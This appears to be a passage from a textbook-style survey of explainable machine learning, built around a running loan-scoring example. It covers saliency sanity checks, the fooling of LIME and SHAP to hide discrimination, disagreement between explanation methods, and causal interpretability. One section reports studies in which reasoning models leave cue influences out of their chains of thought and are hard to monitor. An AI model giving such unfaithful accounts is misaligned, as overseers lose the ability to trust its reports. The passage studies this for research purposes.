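The gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. The gradient of the bank's score is 1 for income and 2 for savings for every applicant. An applicant with average savings gets a marginal Shapley value of 0 for savings, because her savings don't move her score away from the average, but the gradient is still 2. Later methods combine the two ideas. *Gradient × input* multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, and *integrated gradients* adds up the gradients on a path from a baseline input to the actual one. With the average applicant as the baseline, both give our applicant −1 for income and −2 for savings.

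Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. They got 46.4% of the images wrong, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network had learned only from labels such as "dog", not from the positions of objects. The result suggests that the maps often pick out the right object. It doesn't establish that the maps show what the network used, since a map could highlight the dog just because the dog has the sharpest outline.

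### What would have changed the decision?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. In their example, someone is told that she was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Their definition holds all other variables constant. The explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and they argue that none of this requires the public to know how the algorithm works.

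Our applicant needs a score of 0. Changing one feature at a time gives two counterfactuals:

- Savings rise by 1.5, from −1 to 0.5. The score is −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.
- Income rises by 3, from −1 to 2, while savings stay at −1. The score is 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0.

Wachter and colleagues say that an ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible, but which change is smallest depends on how one measures it. If only one feature can change, the smallest change is to savings. If both can change and the bank measures straight-line distance, the smallest change is to raise income by 0.6 and savings by 1.2. She may find a different change easier than either of these. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals and considering which variables each person can change.

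These statements describe the model, so we can make them without knowing what causes what in the world. Wachter and colleagues compare them to explanations of a belief. A man might trust a colleague because she is a Capricorn, and not trust her if she had a different star sign. This explains his belief even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Likewise, our applicant's counterfactuals explain only the bank's score. Whether she could raise her income by 3 while her savings stay the same is a causal question about her life, and we can't answer it from the model.

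This method is the easiest to check of those covered so far, because the bank can run the altered application through the model. However, it shows little about how the model treats other applicants.

### Does the explanation depend on what the model learned?

Ribeiro and colleagues found that non-experts given LIME explanations could tell which of two classifiers would work better on new data. This is good evidence that the explanations were useful for that task, but the experiment measured their faithfulness to the classifiers only indirectly. Researchers have therefore developed tests of the explanations themselves.

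Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. If a saliency map looks the same before and after, it can't depend on what the network learned. They also shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a shirt might have the label "shoe", and trained a network to memorise them. The network got more than 95% of its training examples right but did no better than guessing on new ones. A map that explains how pictures relate to their labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

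Plain gradients passed the test, and so did GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using a late layer of the network. *Guided backpropagation*, which discards negative values while it computes the gradient, produced nearly the same maps however many layers had random weights. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, but the ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative soon had no correlation with the original ranking. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the failing maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. They concluded that people shouldn't judge saliency maps by eye.

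*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the images used. When an image contains one object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight the object, whatever the model's weights. The paper used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these images, so its original failure may partly reflect the choice of images.

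*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the 2018 test to HiT, a new image classifier, and found that randomizing the model's weights changed its maps a great deal. The paper takes this to suggest that the maps show what the model really sees. But the test shows only that the maps depend on the model in some way. They could still misrepresent which parts of the image led to the answer.

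### Can a developer fool an explanation method?

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested whether a dishonest developer could hide discrimination from an auditor. They built models that decided purely by race or gender and disguised them so that the explanations would point to harmless features. The disguise exploits the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP rely on, many of which look unlike any real record. They used records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants.

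With LIME, a harmless feature replaced race as the most important one for every held-out case in the defendant and community data, and replaced gender in 91% of cases in the loan data. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. The simplest disguise worked in 84% of cases for defendants, 85% for loans and 100% for communities. A disguise that used two harmless features worked in only 67% of cases for defendants and 71% for communities. To keep discriminating against real people, the disguised models had to make the same decisions as the originals. Those built to fool LIME always did, and those built to fool SHAP did in 75% to 91% of cases.

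A clean result from LIME or SHAP is weak evidence when the lender knows which method the regulator will use. The experiment doesn't show that explanations of an honestly built model are wrong, but a regulator often can't assume honesty. More recent work on defences includes *SHLIME* (2025).

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with these methods. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Most compared the top features, their order and their signs rather than the numbers themselves, since different methods use different scales.

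Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures and compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words in the same position. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that ranked individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

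Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Suppose someone applies to our bank with an income of −3 and savings of −1. The gradient is twice as large for savings as for income, so it ranks savings first. The marginal Shapley values are −3 for income and −2 for savings, so they rank income first. Both rankings are right about the formula, since the score is more sensitive to savings but her income did more to lower it. Krishna and colleagues found a pattern that fits this. Two methods that measure sensitivity, the plain gradient and a version that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, agreed strongly with each other. So did two that measure contribution, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

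This doesn't excuse every disagreement, because if two methods are meant to estimate the same quantity and give opposite signs, at least one of them is wrong. Practitioners usually had no good way to decide which. When Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and data scientists, in 86% of responses the participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know what to do.

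*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could spare practitioners some confusion, but explanations can agree without being faithful to the model. Slack and colleagues fooled LIME and SHAP separately, and two methods with the same weakness could agree on a false answer.

### The reasons a language model gives

Language models can explain themselves in words. *Reasoning models*, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems, write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. This text is an output of the model rather than something an analyst derived from the model's computation, though it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

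Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the cue probably changed its answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. They consider this promising, though R1 still omitted the influence in about four cases in ten. They also found evidence that reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, make its explanations less faithful.

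The rate depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful hints less than 2% of the time. The 59% is also for DeepSeek-R1, so no single number describes how faithful the model is. These percentages may not apply to the many newer models released since.

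Planted hints are artificial, and models might behave differently without them, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary benchmark questions. One sign of unfaithfulness is giving the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the model may have leaned towards "yes" before writing either. The paper found that reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

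Researchers can also alter the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If a model gives the same answer after researchers insert a mistake into a key step, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. This tests the computation more directly than checking whether the text mentions a hint, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

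An incomplete explanation can still be useful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post by Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at the research organisation METR, whose title proposes that chains of thought "may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'". A model that leaves out a hint may still show the arithmetic it needed for a hard problem. But *Lie to Me* reports research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out important factors. A written explanation can be accurate and still omit the reason a supervisor most needs to know.

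A bank that replaced its formula with a neural network could write its notice using any of the methods in this section, or have a language model write it. The notice would give the applicant an account of the decision, but she couldn't tell from reading it whether it was faithful to the network. Someone with access to the network would have to check. If the notice says she would have been approved with savings of 0.5, one run of the network is enough to check that. If it says savings were the main reason for the refusal, the bank first has to define "main reason", because a feature can matter most by one measure and not by another.

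## When does an explanation state a cause?

When the bank tells our applicant that it would have approved her with savings of 0.5, it makes a claim about its own decision. She could easily mistake this for a claim about borrowers, that building up savings makes a person repay better. In the loan example the first claim is true and the second is false, but to learn that the second is false she would need to know what causes people to repay, which she can't learn from the bank's formula.

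### Structural causal models

Researchers often write down claims about causes as a *structural causal model*, a framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, define it as having four parts:

- the variables that the model accounts for
- background factors, whose causes lie outside the model
- a function for each variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and the background factors
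- a probability distribution for the background factors

The loan example fits this definition once income and prudence have equations too. Income takes its value from a background factor, U₁, and prudence takes its value from another, U₂. The two factors are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.75 respectively.

I = U₁

P = U₂

S = 0.5·I + P

R = 2·I + 2·P

A diagram of this model would have arrows from income and prudence to both savings and repayment, but no arrow between savings and repayment.

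The equals sign in these equations has a direction, with the effect on the left and its causes on the right. Ordinary algebra ignores that direction, so we can rearrange the equations to get R = I + 2·S. This is why the bank's score is perfectly accurate, but the rearranged equation doesn't describe how anyone comes to repay a loan. Pearl complains that until a few decades ago scientists had no mathematical way to state that mud does not cause rain.

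An *intervention* sets a variable from outside. Pearl writes do(S = −1) for an intervention that sets savings to −1. This intervention replaces the equation for savings with S = −1 and leaves the other equations unchanged, so savings no longer depend on income or prudence.

### Three levels of question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels:

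1. *Association* concerns what one observation tells us about another, such as what a symptom tells us about a disease. Its notation is P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where we observe x.
2. *Intervention* concerns what will happen if we do something, such as taking aspirin for a headache. Its notation is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone sets x.
3. *Counterfactual* questions concern what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin. The notation is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ are what actually happened.

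*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out that questions at the second level are usually about the future, and those at the third about something that has already happened.

All three kinds of question have an answer for savings and repayment. The first level concerns people whose savings happen to be −1. They tend to earn less and be less careful with money than other people, with an average income of −0.5 and an average prudence of −0.75. Their mean repayment is therefore 2 × (−0.5) + 2 × (−0.75) = −2.5.

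At the second level, suppose a new tax moves everyone's savings to −1. Incomes and prudence don't change and still average 0, so mean repayment is 0. Low savings are associated with poor repayment in this population but don't cause it.

The third level concerns our applicant in particular. *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) sets out the usual three steps for answering a counterfactual question, called abduction, action and prediction. For her they go as follows:

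1. Work out the background factors from what we know about her. Her income is −1 and her savings are −1, so her prudence is −0.5.
2. Change the variable in question. We replace the equation for savings with S = 0.5.
3. Use the altered equations to calculate the result. Her repayment is 2 × (−1) + 2 × (−0.5) = −3.

She would have repaid just as badly with higher savings, but a different income would have changed her repayment. If her income had been 0.5 and her prudence the same, her repayment would have been 2 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0.

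The bank's score doesn't show any of this, even though anyone can read it and it never makes an error. Its coefficients on savings and income don't measure their effects on repayment. Savings have a coefficient of 2 but no effect, and income has a coefficient of only 1 even though one more unit of income adds 2 to repayment.

### Why more data may not help

The bank might hope to discover the effect of savings by collecting more records. But imagine a second population, in which savings really do help people repay:

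S = 0.5·I + P

R = I + 2·S

Income and prudence vary as before. The bank's records of income, savings and repayment would look the same in both populations, however many it collected, and its score would be perfect in both. Yet setting everyone's savings to −1 would lower mean repayment to −2 in the second population and leave it at 0 in the first. This is why Pearl says that passive observation can't answer questions about interventions, "regardless of how big the data". His argument applies equally to an enormous neural network and a two-term formula if both learn only from such records.

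Sometimes the first two levels give the same answer. People with an income of −1 have a mean repayment of −2, and setting everyone's income to −1 would also give a mean of −2, because nothing in the example influences both income and repayment. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) therefore says only that a question at a higher level cannot *in general* be reduced to a lower one. The two levels give different answers for savings because prudence affects both savings and repayment, which makes prudence a *confounder*.

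When researchers can observe the confounder, they can often correct for it. Xu, Duong and colleagues (2020), in *Causality Learning*, give the example of a drug that older patients are more likely to take, when older patients are also less likely to recover. A researcher can compare people of the same age who did and did not take the drug, and then average over the ages in the population. In symbols, with z for age,

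P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z)

where the sum covers all values of z. This turns a question about an intervention into a calculation from ordinary records, but it relies on the assumption that age is the only confounder. Pearl notes that in a simple case like this one the data can neither confirm nor refute that assumption. Someone has to defend it with knowledge about patients. The bank can't use the method for savings at all, because it doesn't observe prudence.

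An experiment avoids the problem. The bank could pay money into the savings accounts of randomly chosen customers and see whether they repay better than the rest. In the first population, they wouldn't repay any better.

Even experiments leave some counterfactual questions open. Suppose a lender randomly assigns some of its customers to a budgeting course, and half of the customers in each group default. The course may make no difference to anyone. Or half of the customers may default only if they take the course, and the other half only if they don't. The experiment would give the same results in both cases. But a customer who took the course and defaulted would have defaulted without it in the first case and repaid in the second. According to *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025), the Causal Hierarchy Theorem (Bareinboim and colleagues, 2022) formally establishes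 that the three levels form a strict hierarchy.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

In the loan example, savings do cause the score. Janzing and colleagues make this precise by giving every feature two variables. One is the person's true feature, such as the money in her account, and the other is the number entered into the program. The two are normally equal, but an analyst can change the input without changing the true feature. To calculate the effect of changing the inputs, the analyst needs to know only that the inputs cause the output, not what causes what among the customers.

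The table compares the two senses of "cause" for savings.

| Level | Case | Mean repayment | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | People whose savings are −1 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Intervention | Savings set to −1 for everyone | 0 | −2 |
| Counterfactual | Our applicant, had her savings been 0.5 | −3 | 0 |

The columns agree in the first row because the score predicts perfectly. They differ when somebody changes savings instead of observing them, because the score's accuracy depended on savings arising in the usual way, from income and prudence. If our applicant borrowed money from her sister and put it in her account, the bank would approve her, but she would be no more likely to repay the bank than before.

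In the earlier Shapley value calculation, the mean score when only savings are known was −2.5 as a conditional expectation and −2 as a marginal expectation. The conditional expectation reflects an association, while the marginal expectation is the result of an intervention on the program. The method in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) deliberately drops the separation between a person's features and the program's inputs, so that the explanation includes causal relations in the world.

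The bank can test a claim about causes in its model by changing an input and running the model again. This works at all three levels, even for an unreadable neural network, because the bank has the whole program. But running the model can't show how savings affect repayment. For that, the bank needs an experiment on people, or assumptions about them like those in the drug example.

The counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed have the form of Pearl's third level, but they are about the program.

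### The asthma case

The asthma rule that Adams uses to defend explicability comes from a real project of the mid-1990s. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The aim was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

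Another program in the project learned if-then rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In the abstract of an AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that when the researchers asked the doctors about this rule, they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as high-risk patients and often send them straight to intensive care. They received such good care that they died less often than other patients.

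The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If hospitals also gave pregnant women especially aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression instead.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalised additive model with pairwise terms on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. The model was at least as accurate as the black boxes they compared it with, and it also learned the asthma pattern. Because each feature has its own graph, they could see the pattern at once and remove the term or redraw its graph by hand. They also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, which the original project's researchers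 had missed. They suspect the same reason, but say it needs investigating.

The case is good evidence for Rudin's argument that readable models are valuable. But the model showed only an association, and the doctors supplied the causal explanation from their knowledge of hospitals. A reader without that knowledge could have understood the graph perfectly and still concluded that asthma protects people. Caruana and colleagues state that their models are based on correlation, and warn that it is "tempting to interpret them causally" because they are intelligible. They add that the graphs would change if the model were retrained with correlated features added or removed.

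In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Pearl's levels explain why. An insurer wants to know how many asthma patients will die given the care they usually get, which is a question about association. Deciding whether to send a patient home raises a question about an intervention, because the hospital needs to know what will happen if it withholds that care.

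Asthma also differs from savings in the loan example, which have no effect on repayment. Asthma may have lowered these patients' risk by getting them into intensive care sooner. Pearl calls the study of such routes from cause to effect *mediation analysis*. The danger came from using the model to change the early care that had kept the patients alive. The records can't show how high the risk would be without that care, since hospitals usually admitted these patients and it would be unethical to send some home at random. So a doctor who redraws the asthma graph has to rely on her own judgement for the new value.

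### Causality as an aim of interpretability

Early papers on interpretability listed causality among several things that interpretability might help with. Marcinkevičs and Vogt take from Lipton the modest version of this aim, in which people use a readable model or an explanation to form hypotheses about causes. Doshi-Velez and Kim list causality alongside fairness, privacy and several others, and define it as the requirement that a predicted change in output "will occur in the real system". They see an explanation as a way to check this, because a person may notice that it conflicts with what she knows about causes, much as the doctors did with the asthma rule.

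*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) also lists causality, but defines it as whether controlled changes to the input affect the model's behaviour. The bank's use of savings meets this definition but not Doshi-Velez and Kim's. Two auditors using different definitions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the "causality" of the bank's score and both be right.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues made causality one of nine goals of explainable AI. Their table lists seven papers for causality and more than a hundred for informativeness, which means giving people information about the problem that a model is solving. They say that a model finds only correlations and that proving causation takes a great deal of prior knowledge. They add that an explainable model could still suggest possible causes, or support the results of causal methods, because "causation involves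 correlation". It usually does, but if doctors give a helpful drug mainly to their sickest patients, survival may be the same among patients who take it and those who don't. Their introduction is much less cautious, saying that interpretability can act as insurance that a truthful causality underlies the model's reasoning. The bank's formula and the pneumonia model are both interpretable, but neither offers such insurance.

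In 2020, two surveys treated causal explanation as a category of its own. Moraffah and colleagues contrast traditional interpretability with *causal interpretability*, which covers methods for determining what a model would have decided under different conditions. They recast Pearl's levels of causation as levels of interpretability, with traditional methods mostly at the bottom and counterfactual explanations at the top. Xu and colleagues similarly say that traditional interpretable machine learning "focuses on the association instead of the causality".

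Moraffah and colleagues sort the causal methods into four groups:

- methods that estimate how a part of the model, such as a neuron, affects its output
- methods that generate counterfactual explanations
- methods that use causal reasoning to assess fairness
- methods that use interpretability to check causal relationships found in data, or causal inference to make a model interpretable

The category was useful because it drew attention to questions that a list of correlations can't answer. But it uses one name for both causes in the model and causes in the world. The first two groups mostly concern the model, while the third often concerns people. The third includes a test of fairness which requires that a person would have got the same decision if she had belonged to a different demographic group. Changing the entry for "race" in her application isn't enough to test this, since her race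 may also have affected her income, her address and other entries.

The line between traditional and causal methods is also doubtful. Moraffah and colleagues class LIME as traditional and say that traditional methods cannot estimate how altering a feature would change the predictions. Yet LIME works by altering features and recording how the predictions change. Its surrogate may summarize the results poorly, but the procedure intervenes on the model, as does the marginal version of SHAP. Like the counterfactual explanations at the top of the ranking, these methods do not establish causes in the world.

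Xu and colleagues think causal interpretability is extremely difficult to evaluate because there is almost no ground truth to compare results with. This is a serious problem for claims about the world, but researchers can check claims about how an input affects a model's output against the model itself.

### Causability

*Causability*, a different idea despite the similar name, is the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert a specified level of causal understanding effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily in a particular context of use. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues coined the term in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (2019) by analogy with usability, which designers measure by the same three standards. They use *explainability* to mean the technical task of highlighting the parts of a model that contributed to its output.

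"Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine" calls explainability a property of a system and causability a property of a person. This summary is looser than the paper's definition of causability, which describes how well an explanation works for a person. The same explanation could have high causability for a heart specialist and low causability for a medical student.

In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) published the System Causability Scale, a questionnaire for measuring causability. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One is that the explanations helped the user understand causality. Others are that she could change the level of detail, needed no support to understand the explanations, and received them in good time. The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50, so it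 ranges from 0.2 to 1.

As an example, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital used the questionnaire to rate a tool that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from factors such as age, cholesterol and smoking. The tool scored 0.86. One doctor's ratings can show how to fill in the questionnaire, but not whether it measures what it should. Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may not be the same size as the other steps, which makes adding up the ratings questionable.

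A bigger problem is that only two of the ten statements mention causes. A user could strongly disagree with both, strongly agree with the other eight, and still give the system 42 out of 50, or 0.84. A high total may therefore mean mainly that the explanations were clear and convenient.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that an explanation is causally correct, because the questionnaire records what users think of the explanation. Suppose the bank wrongly told its loan officers that saving more makes people repay better, and illustrated this with a clear chart. The officers might sincerely agree that the chart helped them understand causality. Holzinger and colleagues say that measuring the causability of a machine's explanation requires a causal model behind it, or a defined link between the machine's model and a human one, but the questionnaire doesn't check for either. They also say that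 most machine-learning algorithms have no causal model.

An explanation can also state causes correctly but have low causability. The four equations for income, prudence, savings and repayment are a complete and correct causal account of the loan example. But if the bank printed them on its notice, most applicants would understand less about the causes of repayment than they would from one sentence saying that income and care with money matter and savings don't.

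## How does causal knowledge change an explanation?

Explanations made after training describe a model, but a person with some causal knowledge can sometimes read them as descriptions of the world too. This knowledge can also change the explanation. At the bank, it can change how much of a low score we attribute to income and how large a pay rise we tell an applicant she needs.

### When does a plot show a cause?

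A *partial dependence plot* shows how a model's average prediction varies with one feature. To draw one for savings, an analyst sets the savings of every past applicant to −2, leaves the rest of their records alone, runs the model on all of them and averages the scores. She repeats this for other values of savings and joins the points. The height of the plot at x is

PD(x) = Σ f(x, z) · P(z)

where z stands for the other features and the sum covers all their values.

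Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that this is the same formula as Pearl's *back-door adjustment*, which estimates the effect of an intervention from ordinary records. The drug example in the previous section used it, with age as z. A well-trained model approximates the average outcome for each combination of features, so anyone who draws the plot is also carrying out the adjustment. The plot shows the feature's effect on the real outcome if two conditions hold:

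1. None of the other features is an effect of the feature in the plot.
2. The other features block every *back-door path*, which is a connection between the feature and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the feature. Roughly, they have to account for everything that influences both.

The bank's plots are straight lines, with a slope of 2 for savings and 1 for income. Neither slope matches the true effect on repayment, which is 0 for savings and 2 for income.

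The savings plot breaks the second condition because prudence influences both savings and repayment, and the bank has no record of it. The income plot breaks the first condition because it holds savings fixed while income varies, even though savings are partly an effect of income. Nothing in the example influences both income and repayment. If two people have equal savings and one earns one unit more, the higher earner must be 0.5 units less prudent. Her extra income adds 2 to her repayment and her lower prudence subtracts 1, so the plot has a slope of 1.

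The bank could get the effect of income right by leaving savings out, since a model fitted to income alone gives income a weight of 2. The bank can't fix the savings plot in a similar way, and it can't detect the problem from the plot, because the plot looks the same in the second population from the previous section. In that population, savings do help people repay, and the slope of 2 is correct.

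Zhao and Hastie apply this kind of reading to house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assume that air pollution causes none of the other recorded features, such as the crime rate, and that those features include all the common causes of pollution and prices. Plots from three black-box models then suggest that pollution makes little difference to prices until it reaches a fairly high level, where prices drop. They leave open whether the drop is causal, and say their causal assumptions rest on their own judgement.

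Zhao and Hastie's second Boston example concerns distance from the city's employment centres. Average prices rise with distance, but when they drew a separate curve for each area, changing only the distance and keeping the area's other features the same, the curves fell. They suggest that houses further out are worth more because of other things that come with the location, perhaps less crime, while people will pay extra for the closer of two otherwise similar areas. The rise is an estimate of the *total effect* of distance, and the fall is an estimate of its *controlled direct effect*, the effect that remains when the intermediate causes are held fixed.

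A hidden factor can also distort a direct effect. In the loan example, savings do not affect repayment, so holding them fixed would leave the effect of income at 2. The bank's plot shows an effect of 1 because prudence influences both savings and repayment.

According to Zhao and Hastie, a causal reading needs a good predictive model, a suitable plot and knowledge of the causal structure. They recommend using the plots to find hypotheses for a more careful study, not to replace a randomised experiment. Our bank has a perfect model and an accurate plot, so it lacks only knowledge of the causal structure.

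### Should Shapley values follow the causes?

Marginal Shapley values use the same averages as partial dependence plots. When only our applicant's savings were known, her expected score was −2, which is the height of the savings plot at −1. Janzing and colleagues defend these averages with the back-door formula, but they take the program's output as the outcome, not repayment. Both conditions then hold automatically, because changing one input doesn't change the others, and only the inputs affect the output.

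In *Causal Shapley Values*, Tom Heskes and colleagues apply the intervention to the person instead. They define the expected score when only the features in T are known as

v(T) = E[ f(X) | do(X_T = x_T) ]

and let the intervention change the other features as it would in the world. If we set someone's income to −1, her savings fall to −0.5 on average, and her expected score is −1 + 2 × (−0.5) = −2. If we set her savings to −1 instead, her income stays at its average of 0, and her expected score is again −2. With both features set, the score is −3. Averaging over the two orders gives our applicant

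income: ½ × [(−2 − 0) + (−3 − (−2))] = −1.5

savings: ½ × [(−2 − 0) + (−3 − (−2))] = −1.5

The method can also separate direct from indirect effects. Of the −1.5 for income, −1 comes from income's own place in the formula and −0.5 comes from its effect on savings. All of the −1.5 for savings is direct.

The conditional version gives savings more than this because low savings are evidence of a low income. But cutting someone's savings doesn't cut her pay, so the causal version ignores that evidence. All three versions divide the same −3:

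| Version | Income | Savings | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −1 | −2 | How did the program use the figures on her application? |
| Conditional | −1.25 | −1.75 | How much did learning each figure change the score we would expect? |
| Causal | −1.5 | −1.5 | How much did her income and savings lower her score, including through their effects on each other? |

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compare a day in October 2012 with a day in December, both about 13 °C, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. The causal values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, so they distinguished a cool October day from a mild December one. Heskes and colleagues think this is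 closer to how people explain things, since people compare an event with what is normal in the circumstances. They did not test this on users, and the conference's meta-review of *Causal Shapley Values* reports that some reviewers found the experimental illustration "very sketchy".

A drawback of the causal version is that it can credit features the model doesn't use. Suppose the bank stopped using income and scored people with 2.5·S, which is the best prediction of repayment from savings alone. Our applicant would score −2.5. The marginal values would be 0 for income and −2.5 for savings, and the causal values would be −0.625 for income and −1.875 for savings. The causal values would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the formula contains income, and Janzing and colleagues criticise conditional values for this kind of result. But an auditor who wanted to know whether low pay puts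 people at a disadvantage would learn more from the causal values, because low pay does reduce scores by reducing savings.

Experiments haven't settled the disagreement. Janzing and colleagues compared marginal and conditional values on linear models of smartphone motion data and found that the marginal values had smaller errors. But the researchers measured error against each feature's weight times its difference from the average, which is the marginal value for a linear model. They therefore assumed that the user wants to know about the program, an assumption Heskes and colleagues dispute.

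Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, object that ordinary Shapley values ignore causal structure. Users who want to trace a score to its root cause can instead use asymmetric Shapley values, which count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. For our applicant, income has to come before savings, so income gets −2 and savings get −1. Heskes and colleagues found that asymmetric values can be unstable. In their example, a network returns 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is "yes". When the output is 1, each input gets ¼. If the analyst assumes that the first input comes before the second, the values jump to 0 and ½, even if the first has no effect on the second.

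None of these values shows what makes people repay. The causal version gives our applicant −1.5 for savings, although savings have no effect on repayment. The bank's formula uses savings as a stand-in for prudence, and knowing that income affects savings doesn't correct that. Heskes and colleagues write that each contribution is meant to estimate a feature's total effect "on the target", but in the loan example it estimates only the effect on the bank's prediction of the target.

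### What should the applicant do?

Our applicant may care less about why the bank refused her than about how to get a loan next time. *Recourse* is an action she can take to get a different decision. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) note that recourse is limited to things a person could feasibly change, and that predicting the results of her actions requires a reliable causal model.

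One of the counterfactual explanations we gave her earlier was that the bank would have approved her if her income had been 3 higher and her savings the same. As advice, this overstates what she needs, because people who earn more also save more. In a 2021 paper, *Algorithmic Recourse*, Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera proposed looking for the least costly intervention instead of the nearest counterfactual. The calculation has the same three steps as Pearl's counterfactuals:

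1. **Abduction.** Her income and savings are both −1, so her prudence is −0.5.
2. **Action.** Raise her income by 1.5, to 0.5, and leave the equation for savings in place.
3. **Prediction.** Her savings become 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25. Her score is 0.5 + 2 × (−0.25) = 0, and the bank approves her.

She needs only half the pay rise that the counterfactual explanation suggests. This matters because someone told she must raise her income by 3 may give up. The smaller figure is right only if her savings respond to a pay rise as the equation predicts, which may take years, and the bank still uses the same formula by then.

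She could also raise her savings by 1.5, to 0.5, which would bring her score to 0, just as the higher income would. But the higher income would also raise her repayment from −3 to 0, as the previous section calculated, so it would *improve* her as a borrower. Topping up her account with her sister's money would leave her repayment at −3, so it would only *game* the score. She could do this without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by following the bank's own advice.

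"Save more" can still be good advice. Suppose she became more careful with money, and her prudence rose from −0.5 to 1. Her savings would rise to 0.5 as before, but her repayment would also rise, to 2 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = 0. The bank would see an income of −1 and savings of 0.5 in both cases, so it couldn't tell whether she had become more prudent or had borrowed the money.

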